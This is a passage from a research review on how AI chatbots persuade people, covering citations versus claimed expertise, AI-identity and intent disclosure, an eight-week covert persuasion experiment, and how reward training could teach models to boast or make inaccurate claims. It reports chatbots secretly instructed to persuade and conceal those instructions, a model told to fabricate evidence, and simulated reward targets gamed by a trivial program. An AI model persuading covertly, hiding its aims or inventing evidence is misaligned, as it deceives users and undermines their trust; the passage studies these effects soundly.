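One of the AI's messages cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, for the claim that steel had reached 1,000°C, putting a source and a fact in the same sentence. The rating instructions make the two even harder to separate because they define using credible sources as introducing *information* from reliable sources.

Costello and colleagues also used language models to extract and classify the factual claims in each message. The number of specific, checkable claims in the first message correlated at 0.44 with the sources score but only 0.14 with the facts score. After adjusting for version, the figures were 0.41 and −0.19. Messages that scored high on sources therefore tended to contain more concrete facts. The facts score seems to have measured mainly how thoroughly the AI rebutted the person's case. People may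 have been responding to the concrete facts and paying little attention to who vouched for them.

Another of their analyses counts against that explanation. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, the number of specific claims had essentially no relationship with belief change. Larger changes were associated with a larger share of reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true, such as how many people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for 50 years. Unlike the strategy regression, this analysis adjusted for topic. Naming sources may therefore add something beyond the facts, or the apparent benefit of sources may come partly from the choice of topic, and the existing data aren't enough to tell which.

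### What people said had persuaded them

After the first experiment, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments. Of the 584 people whose answers they analysed, most cited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The number impressed by the AI itself was even smaller, because the expertise and trustworthiness category also included praise for the AI's sources.

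People whose belief hadn't fallen often complained of shallow answers, thin evidence or bias. One wrote, "I wanted their sources." Another had "zero trust in AI".

These accounts support the importance of evidence, but participants were asked about the AI's comments, so they had little reason to mention who was making them. People also don't always know why they changed their minds, and being convinced by evidence is a more flattering explanation than believing a computer.

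Participants who trusted AI more did change their beliefs more. Before the conversation, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they generally trusted new AI technologies like ChatGPT. Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with two earlier ones, giving 2,594 participants. Each additional point of trust went with an extra 2.13 points of belief change, compared with the control groups. People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved by about 11 points, so trust wasn't necessary, but those one standard deviation above average moved by 17.5, about 60% further. Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so the more trusting people may have differed in other ways too.

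Evidence and trust also work together. A moon-landing sceptic who hears from an AI that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod to hold it out has to look it up or take the AI's word for it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue on similar grounds that researchers may credit arguments with effects that come partly from deference to a machine. Results from the no-evidence version suggest that deference has little effect when the AI offers only an opinion, but it could still affect whether people accept the facts the AI offers.

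### Arguing with voters

Evidence also seems to matter in politics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and examined 27 strategies the models used. Supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The models used emotional appeals, attempts to pre-empt objections and explicit calls to vote less often, and these were less persuasive. As in the analysis on conspiracy theories, a weakness is that the models chose their own strategies.

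In Canada and Poland, the researchers also randomly assigned some voters to a chatbot that had to avoid facts and evidence. PsyPost reports that this made the chatbots less than half as persuasive. The effects on voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre increased the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in the first round of the Polish election. Relatively few people switch their vote after one conversation, so a real difference would be easy to miss.

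Some of the models' claims were inaccurate, especially when they supported right-wing candidates, but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the models were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. In much larger experiments on British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made AI more persuasive, mainly by getting it to give more information, also made it less accurate.

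Evidence may have less effect on questions of value. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people read or debate an AI's case on controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Opinions barely changed. In the debates, stances were most likely to change in exchanges where participants told personal stories. This doesn't contradict the finding that an AI's stories did little to change conspiracy beliefs, because here the participants told the stories.

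### Citations that few people check

If citations work because people can check them, false or irrelevant ones should be much less effective. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 300 people. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer as links, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

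Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and similar differences, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13-point increase could easily be chance. Their analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

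People seldom checked the citations. They hovered over one, which revealed its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they hovered over random links, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. Yet finding an irrelevant link didn't noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

There is stronger evidence that links and citations increase trust even when they are incorrect or invented. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports this effect for AI search results, from a preregistered experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. People who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them.

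Bayes' rule shows when this trust is a mistake. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are right, and it can find a citation for 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. The probability that a cited answer is right is then

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 ≈ 0.88

If the chatbot can also attach a link to 90% of its wrong answers, the probability that a cited answer is right falls back to 0.70, and the citation is no evidence of accuracy. Readers who learned to trust citations when they were hard to fake would still feel reassured.

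Both experiments measured trust in answers to questions, though, and neither tested whether citations help an AI change a belief that someone already holds.

### Why a citation might do better than a boast

Citing sources was associated with more persuasion in the conspiracy conversations, while credibility talk was associated with less in the conversations that Moore and colleagues studied. The two results come from different models, topics and scoring methods, and neither shows causation. The conspiracy study's 16 strategies also did not include self-praise. So there is no direct evidence yet that an AI would be more persuasive if it cited sources instead of praising itself, but there are reasons to expect it.

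The best-supported reason is that a citation usually comes with content, such as the crash figures in the roundabout example, while a claim of expertise doesn't. Randomised comparisons with versions that gave no evidence show that removing content can greatly weaken an AI's case.

People rarely check citations, so being able to check them probably matters less than it should. The possibility may still reassure people, because they might assume a chatbot wouldn't give a false citation that anyone could look up.

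A citation also lets the AI appeal to expertise without praising itself, which could help if people dislike boastful machines as they dislike boastful authors. But in the conspiracy experiments, the information-only AI was much less warm than the standard one and just as persuasive, which suggests that being likeable wasn't important. This is only weak evidence against the idea that citations help by avoiding boasts, because an AI that lacks warmth may annoy people less than one that brags.

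To separate these explanations, a study would need to vary the source and the content of messages independently. One group of residents could read the crash figures alone, and a second could read the same figures credited to the state transport department. A third group could read only that the department recommends roundabouts, and a fourth only that the chatbot is an expert. If the department's recommendation persuaded residents no better than the chatbot's claim of expertise, the advantage of citations would come from the facts they include.

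The result would also depend on what residents think of the department. In the transcripts that Wardle and colleagues examined, one participant was "not as quick to trust official government sources", and another thought the AI believed anything it was told. Citing the government to someone who suspects it of a cover-up may only make the chatbot look naive.

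## Does disclosing that the speaker is an AI, or that it aims to persuade, weaken its effect?

Someone other than the speaker can also attach a notice disclosing that a message comes from an AI (identity disclosure) or what the speaker is trying to persuade people of (intent disclosure). In experiments so far, identity disclosure alone has hardly changed what people come to believe, although it often lowers their opinion of the sender. Intent disclosure halved the AI's persuasive effect in one large experiment and made no detectable difference in a smaller one.

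### Labels that name an AI

The simplest test of identity disclosure is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message about it. One randomly assigned group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

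Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). So compared with no label, the AI label probably reduced the message's effect by at most 1.7 points, or less than a fifth. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

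Both labels claimed expertise, so messages with a plain "written by AI" label might persuade less. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, a style that Gallegos and colleagues suspect is unusually resistant to labels. The AI label may have had a small disadvantage against the human one. Older participants responded 3.1 points worse to it, and among participants who believed the label they saw, the gap between AI and human grew to 1.8 points, just short of significance. But about 11% of the human-label group disbelieved their label, compared with 5% of the AI-label group, so excluding the doubters may have left the human-label group more trusting than the AI-label group.

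The AI label told many readers something they didn't already know, but it didn't change how much the message shifted their views. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Similarly, in the conspiracy conversations of Boissin and colleagues, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when presented as an "AI" and as an "expert".

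An AI label may even help a message on divisive subjects. In experiments by Lu and Tormala, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more receptive to an opposing view, and more willing to share the arguments for it, when they thought it came from an AI instead of a person. If some readers consider an AI less partisan and others distrust it, the two reactions could cancel out and the label would appear to have no effect.

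### Judging the argument and judging the sender

Several other experiments have found that AI labels do harm, but most of them didn't measure persuasion. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, about subjects such as melanoma and antibiotics. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts. Others saw no label, or a notice that no AI was involved. The researchers had no reason to think AI had made any of the posts.

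The AI labels lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, where the average was 6.1. Saying that AI had only "edited" the posts didn't help. People also learned less from labelled posts. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, and the labels reduced this by roughly 3 percentage points. Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17% less knowledge, but their regression coefficient of −0.19 corresponds to 17% lower *odds* of answering a question correctly.

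Another group learned about the AI only after reading all four posts. They then saw a notice saying that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. This group's trust in the CDC was 0.50 points lower than that of people who had seen an AI label from the start. Long and colleagues conclude that early disclosure weakens the message but protects the agency, while late disclosure damages the agency. However, the experiment had no group that learned about the AI late without also being told that the CDC had chosen not to disclose it, so the concealment may have bothered people more than the AI did. People who saw an early label didn't rate the CDC as significantly more transparent than people who saw no label did.

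The penalty can be harsher for personal messages. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes experiments, run with Jiaqi Zhu, in which more than 1,300 Americans judged the senders of AI-written messages, such as an apology. People who knew that AI had written the message called the sender "lazy" or "insincere", while those who believed a person had written the same words used terms like "genuine" and "thoughtful". People who knew nothing about the author judged the sender as favourably as those who thought a person had written the message. Even frequent AI users were no more suspicious.

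An apology is partly evidence that the sender cared enough to write it, and an AI label removes some of that evidence. But the relevance of factual evidence, such as crash figures for a roundabout, doesn't depend on how much effort went into writing it down.

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what they measured. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds about a policy, while the experiments on health posts and apologies measured what people thought of a text or its sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change but not whether people consider AI outreach legitimate.

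Two experiments fit this explanation less well. In the first, Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, gave 232 office workers emails in which one employee advised another. The workers estimated, before and after reading, how likely the second employee was to take the advice. When the email ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)", their estimates moved about 7 points less towards the advice. This effect was smaller than that of the sender's reliability (about 21 points) or the argument's strength (about 19). But, as in the experiment by Teigen and colleagues, the participants were predicting what somebody else would do, so the email may have persuaded them more than their estimates suggest.

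The second, Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), found that a label could make false information more credible. In the study, 433 people in China rated eight AI-written posts about food and health, four true and four false, from 1 (not at all reliable) to 5 (extremely reliable). Posts appeared at random with or without a red notice stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and, based on the regression estimates, raised that of false ones by about 0.71. People rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, but this advantage disappeared when the notice was shown.

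Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts explanations. They think favourable attitudes to AI in China may contribute. The way the posts were written might also explain the result. The researchers had GPT-4 make the true posts by rewriting articles that debunked rumours, and the false posts by imitating pseudoscientific posts that spread them. The notice might therefore have affected corrections and rumours differently, regardless of which were true. With only four posts of each kind, all on two topics, the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that AI labels generally promote falsehoods. The study measured credibility ratings, so it doesn't show that labelled rumours changed anybody's beliefs about food or health.

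### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared both kinds of disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policies with a GPT-5.6 Terra chatbot that argued for it. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They chose policies on which an AI had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study, so that there would be a persuasive effect for disclosure to reduce.

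One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card before the chat with the European Union's badge for AI-generated content and a statement that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group's card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and revealed that it was not supposed to admit this. It quoted part of the instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. This group's banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

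Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller card. The chatbot received no information about which group a person was in, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the disclosure.

The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no disclosure to the AI label, and from the AI label to the fuller card.

| Outcome | Adding the AI label | Adding purpose and instructions |
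|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy (0 to 100) | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0 to 100) | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1 to 7) | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was manipulative (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Counterarguing (1 to 7) | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1 to 7) | −0.05 | −0.34 |
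| Disapproval of the organisation behind it (1 to 7) | −0.04 | +0.35 |

All of the effects in the right-hand column were statistically significant except the one on anger, while none in the middle column was. For persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found evidence that the AI label made practically no difference. They had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points that way, and the 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from −1.97 to 2.08.

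The label probably had no effect in this experiment because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Among those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. That can't fully explain the results for the policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested, because readers who saw no label often guessed wrong about who wrote them. Together, the two experiments suggest that an AI label has little effect on persuasion, whether or not people already know that they are dealing with an AI, at least when the AI argues with evidence.

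The fuller card therefore produced a backfire but no boomerang. It is less certain how much of the remaining 6.3 points came from persuasion, because the experiment had no group that chatted about something unrelated.

The result also seems to hold across policies. The card's estimated effect was negative for all 60, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls the estimates for individual policies towards the average. Splitting the policies into a more and a less persuadable half gave reductions of 7.6 points in one half and 6.2 in the other.

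About a fifth of the people who saw the fuller card didn't correctly recall the disclosure of intent. If the card affected only those who remembered it, the reduction among them would be about 8.6 points. But these participants had to keep the card on screen for ten seconds and complete at least two rounds of conversation, while people in a real campaign could skip the card or leave the chat.

The card revealed several things at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. A warning that a chatbot has secret instructions reveals both that it aims to persuade and that it has been hiding this. A chatbot that openly said "I'm going to argue for the roundabout" might lose less influence, because it wouldn't be hiding its aim.

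Some of the reduction might also come from people underreporting how much their attitudes changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may not like to admit, a few minutes later, that it did. The experiment used only self-reported attitudes, so it can't rule this out.

### Counterarguing without much anger

Counterarguing, one of the two parts of reactance, clearly rose in this experiment's questionnaires. Anger, the other part, stayed low, averaging between 1.7 and 1.9 out of 7 in all three groups. The chat logs also showed more counterarguing. About 15.5% of people who had seen the fuller card wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. People who had seen the fuller card also stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so they weren't just disengaging.

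This looks more like people recognising and examining a persuasion attempt than resenting a threat to their freedom. But the evidence doesn't rule out some anger. The confidence interval for the change in anger ran from −0.02 to 0.27, and a comparison with the group that saw no disclosure showed a small increase that was significant before any correction for multiple tests.

Even so, anger can't explain much. The card raised anger by 0.11 standard deviations and counterarguing by 0.31. If the correlations with persuasion in the meta-analysis on forceful language were causal and applied here, anger would account for about 0.11 × 0.23 × 27 ≈ 0.7 points of lost persuasion, and counterarguing for about 0.31 × 0.18 × 27 ≈ 1.5 points, where 27 is the standard deviation of people's final attitudes. Together they would account for only about a third of the 6.8-point reduction. This estimate is crude,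 because the correlations come from other kinds of messages and questionnaires measure thoughts badly, but it suggests that much of the reduction could have come from people simply giving the chatbot's word less weight.

They would have had good reason to. Suppose the resident in the roundabout example is undecided and thinks a neutral adviser would argue for the roundabout 80% of the time if it were safer, and 30% of the time if it weren't. Before considering any facts, the resident who hears such an adviser argue in favour should be

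(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

confident that it is safer. If the resident then learns that the adviser had instructions to argue in favour whatever the truth, the choice of side carries no information, and confidence should return to 50%. The crash figures still count for something, although the resident should wonder which figures the adviser left out. On this account, disclosing the aim should weaken the chatbot without making it useless, and nobody needs to get angry.

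Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured anger and counterarguing after people had reported their final attitudes, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. Some people may have decided they weren't convinced and only then remembered arguing back. Random assignment supports the finding that the card affected persuasion, but the evidence for any explanation of that effect is weaker.

### An announcement with no detectable cost

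Costello and colleagues also disclosed the AI's aim in one version of their experiment on conspiracy theories, telling 132 participants before the conversation that it would try to change their minds. These participants' belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. After adjustment for starting belief, the drop was 1.8 points smaller with disclosure. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger.

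The results of the two experiments are closer than "halved" and "no detectable effect" imply. The fuller card in Britain reduced the chatbot's influence by about 54% (confidence interval roughly 35% to 73%). The announcement in the conspiracy experiment reduced it by about 16%, with an interval from a 56% reduction to a 23% increase. A true reduction of 40% would be consistent with both results. If I treat the percentages as ordinary estimates, the difference between them isn't statistically significant.

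Costello and colleagues calculated at least a 97% probability that the AI kept half or more of its effect after the announcement. A loss as large as the British one is therefore unlikely there, but a smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

If the difference is real, the wording could explain it. The British card named the position, quoted the instructions and revealed the order to keep quiet about them, and a banner kept the warning in view. A notice that an AI will try to change your mind gives people much less reason to be suspicious.

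The effect of disclosure could also depend on the topic. Someone who has just explained why they think the moon landings were faked, and then reads three messages arguing that they weren't, will almost certainly notice that the AI is trying to change their mind, so announcing that aim adds little. Conspiracy theories also tend to depend on factual claims, such as whether a flag could stand out without wind, and the answer is the same whoever gives it. Policies usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so it matters more that the speaker has agreed to present only one side.

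Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each wording on both kinds of topic. They would need far more than 132 people per group to detect a small or moderate difference.

### Warnings of political bias

A disclosure that doesn't mention persuasion can also give people a reason to doubt an AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

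Beforehand, some participants read a general notice that AI systems may be biased and are not a definitive source of truth. Others read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A third group read that warning plus facts that seemed to tie Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, with a photograph of Altman beside one of the party's leaders. The rest read nothing. The table shows how far agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

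| What people read first | Fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice made no significant difference, reducing persuasion by an estimated 0.03 points. So people responded when the bias was against their own side, not to the mere mention of bias. The extra material about Altman added little, and the difference between the two partisan warnings could easily be due to chance.

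The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that it worked only on committed partisans or on people who already distrusted AI.

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, but weren't noticeably more dismissive, according to a language model that compared the transcripts. If they had merely stopped listening, they should have written less. People in the British experiment who knew the chatbot's purpose also argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warnings made people defend their political side, but it is hard to tell from the transcripts whether people were doing that or scrutinizing the arguments carefully.

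These warnings described skewed training data and a bias that might be inadvertent but left out ChatGPT's instructions to persuade, so they didn't disclose intent. They show that doubts about a speaker's neutrality can make it less persuasive even when it is trying to be truthful. A warning like this protects people from a dishonest chatbot but also makes it harder for an honest one to correct a mistake.

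### Open persuasion and covert persuasion

An eight-week field experiment appears to show that hiding an AI's aim to persuade is a worse strategy than revealing it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the users with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

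Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

But the two groups differed in much more than openness. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the chatbot did mention basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People in the open group also gave their final answers right after the chat, while those in the covert group might have seen a remark about basic income weeks earlier.

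Rarity doesn't fully explain why covert persuasion had less effect than open persuasion. Velez and colleagues estimated that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than others. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household bills is probably a weak argument.

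Another test in the same project suggests that covert instructions can work when people are discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to talk to the chatbot about social media. It had hidden instructions to be positive about social media with some users, and it gave others a balanced account. The hidden instructions made opinions 0.168 standard deviations more favourable, and 0.101 standard deviations of that effect remained three weeks later.

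The open conversation shows that people can recognise persuasion and still change their minds. Participants rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, yet they moved a long way towards the persuasive chatbot's position. They might have moved further if they had been less aware of the persuasion, but the experiment has no comparison to test this.

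Users in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations on each measure. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their trust in it had not measurably fallen. That is bad for a company even if the persuasion succeeds.

To test whether hiding a conversation's purpose makes it more persuasive, researchers have to give everyone the same conversation and tell only some of them its purpose, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

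## Which ways of persuading will capable models learn?

Training makes a language model more likely to write the kinds of reply that earned a high score, or reward. A model can therefore learn to boast or cite figures without anyone planning it, if replies that do so earn higher rewards. To predict whether models will learn to claim authority, we need to know who or what supplies the reward.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to win support for the roundabout, and the chatbot can either say "Trust me, I'm an expert" or give the crash figures. Real residents' support rises 4 points after the boast and 10 after the figures. But testing on real residents is slow and costs money, so the developer also writes a simulated target, a program that stands in for a resident. Its simulated support rises 12 points after the boast and 9 after the figures.

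A simple training rule changes the odds of boasting after each round:

new odds of boasting = old odds × e^(0.1 × (reward for boasting − reward for figures))

The difference in reward is −6 with real residents, so each round cuts the odds of boasting by 45%. It is +3 with the simulated target, so each round raises those odds by 35%. The table shows the result after ten rounds for a chatbot that starts out boasting half the time.

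| Who supplies the reward | Replies that boast | Effect on the simulated target | Effect on real residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Real residents | 0.2% | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Simulated target | 95% | 11.9 | 4.3 |

A developer who used only the simulated target would see the score rise from 10.5 to 11.9 and probably conclude that the chatbot had improved, although its effect on residents had fallen from 7.0 to 4.3. A reward that combined simulated and real results would still favor boasting unless the residents' results counted for more than a third of it.

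Companies mostly train chatbots to give answers that people or other models rate highly, and to complete tasks that software can check. If authoritative-sounding answers get higher ratings, a model could learn to claim authority even if nobody set out to train it to persuade.

### When people supply the reward

The best evidence on reward from real people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British political issues, which used 19 language models and had 76,977 participants, counting repeat participants each time they took part. In each persuasive conversation, the AI received one of eight instructions at random.

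| Instruction | Main idea | Part played by authority |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Give new facts and evidence | Cite studies and expert opinions |
| Debate | Combine many arguments, like a professional advocate | Appeal to authority is one of 13 suggested devices |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | Mention endorsements from respected figures |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about someone the AI has supposedly met online | None |
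| Moral reframing | Connect the issue to the person's values | None |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | None |
| Mixed | Use whichever of these seem strongest | Any of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | None specified |

The prompt telling the AI to provide information moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. The mixed prompt, which let the AI choose its own methods, was less persuasive than the information prompt. The models evidently didn't choose the most persuasive methods on their own, so training on people's reactions could improve their choices.

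No prompt told the AI to claim expertise, so the experiments don't show how well that works compared with the other strategies. Among the strategies tested, the information prompt produced the most checkable claims per conversation (the information density), and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few prompts the 95% interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

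Hackenburg and colleagues then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's belief. At every turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model predicted would change the listener's belief the most.

With two of Meta's Llama models, this added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. The AI also made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made them more accurate but added only 0.26 points of persuasion, which could be due to chance.

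The extra claims probably explain only part of the gain from selection. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must have rewarded something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or a more authoritative tone. Researchers could test this by scoring the chosen and rejected drafts for credibility talk.

Selecting among drafts can only amplify what a model already writes. If one reply in 50 claims expertise, about 22% of 12-draft batches will include such a reply, so the system can't send one more often than that, even if it always rates those replies highest. Training the model itself removes this limit, because each round makes the rewarded replies more common in the next batch.

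The system also never chose between strategies. All the drafts for a reply followed the same prompt, so when the prompt called for storytelling, the system could only choose among stories. Hackenburg and colleagues expect selection across prompts to work better, since the drafts would differ more. Selection added only about 0.6 points, on average, for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which may be because their drafts were more alike.

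### Does lying pay?

The researchers told one version of the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the version with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be chance. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what lying adds. Across all the experimental conditions, inaccurate claims also didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

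That is less reassuring than it sounds, because inaccuracy didn't make the AI less persuasive either. If people reward a chatbot for making more claims and don't penalise false ones, training won't favour accuracy as the chatbot runs out of good facts. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with overall averages of 5.6 claims and 16%.

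Training for other purposes can have larger effects than deliberate training for persuasion. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behavior, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show which rewards caused it.

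### What expert persuaders couldn't match

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against people with much more practice at persuasion. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

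| Persuader | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best ordinary people from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, which was only about 1.6 more per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these should have added about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect. The debaters actually gained 1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

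The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but not because it sounded more certain. It used fewer intensifying words than they did, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for both differences didn't shrink its lead. This fits the idea that information persuades people more than a show of confidence does. But the researchers had told the AI to provide information, so we can't infer from its success how it would have chosen to persuade.

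Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

A reward based on what people believe straight after a conversation also does not depend on whether the change lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A developer who rewarded only lasting changes might train a model that persuades differently, but would have to wait months for each score.

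### When a machine supplies the reward

Simulated targets are attractive for training because they give scores within seconds. Moore and colleagues compared three of them. The first was a language model playing a person, and the second was a language model that also received a map of related beliefs. The third, a Bayesian target, stored a probability for each belief in such a map, where, for example, the belief that short videos damage attention could affect the belief that social media are making people stupid. For this target, a language model split each message into separate arguments, a program adjusted the relevant probabilities, and a language model wrote the reply.

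Six persuaders argued with these targets. Five were language models from major developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth was a "naive" program that answered every message with the same sentence, which said either that the proposition was true or that it was false.

| Simulated target | Rank of the naive program among six persuaders |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | 2nd |
| Language model with a map of beliefs | 1st |
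| Bayesian target | 6th |
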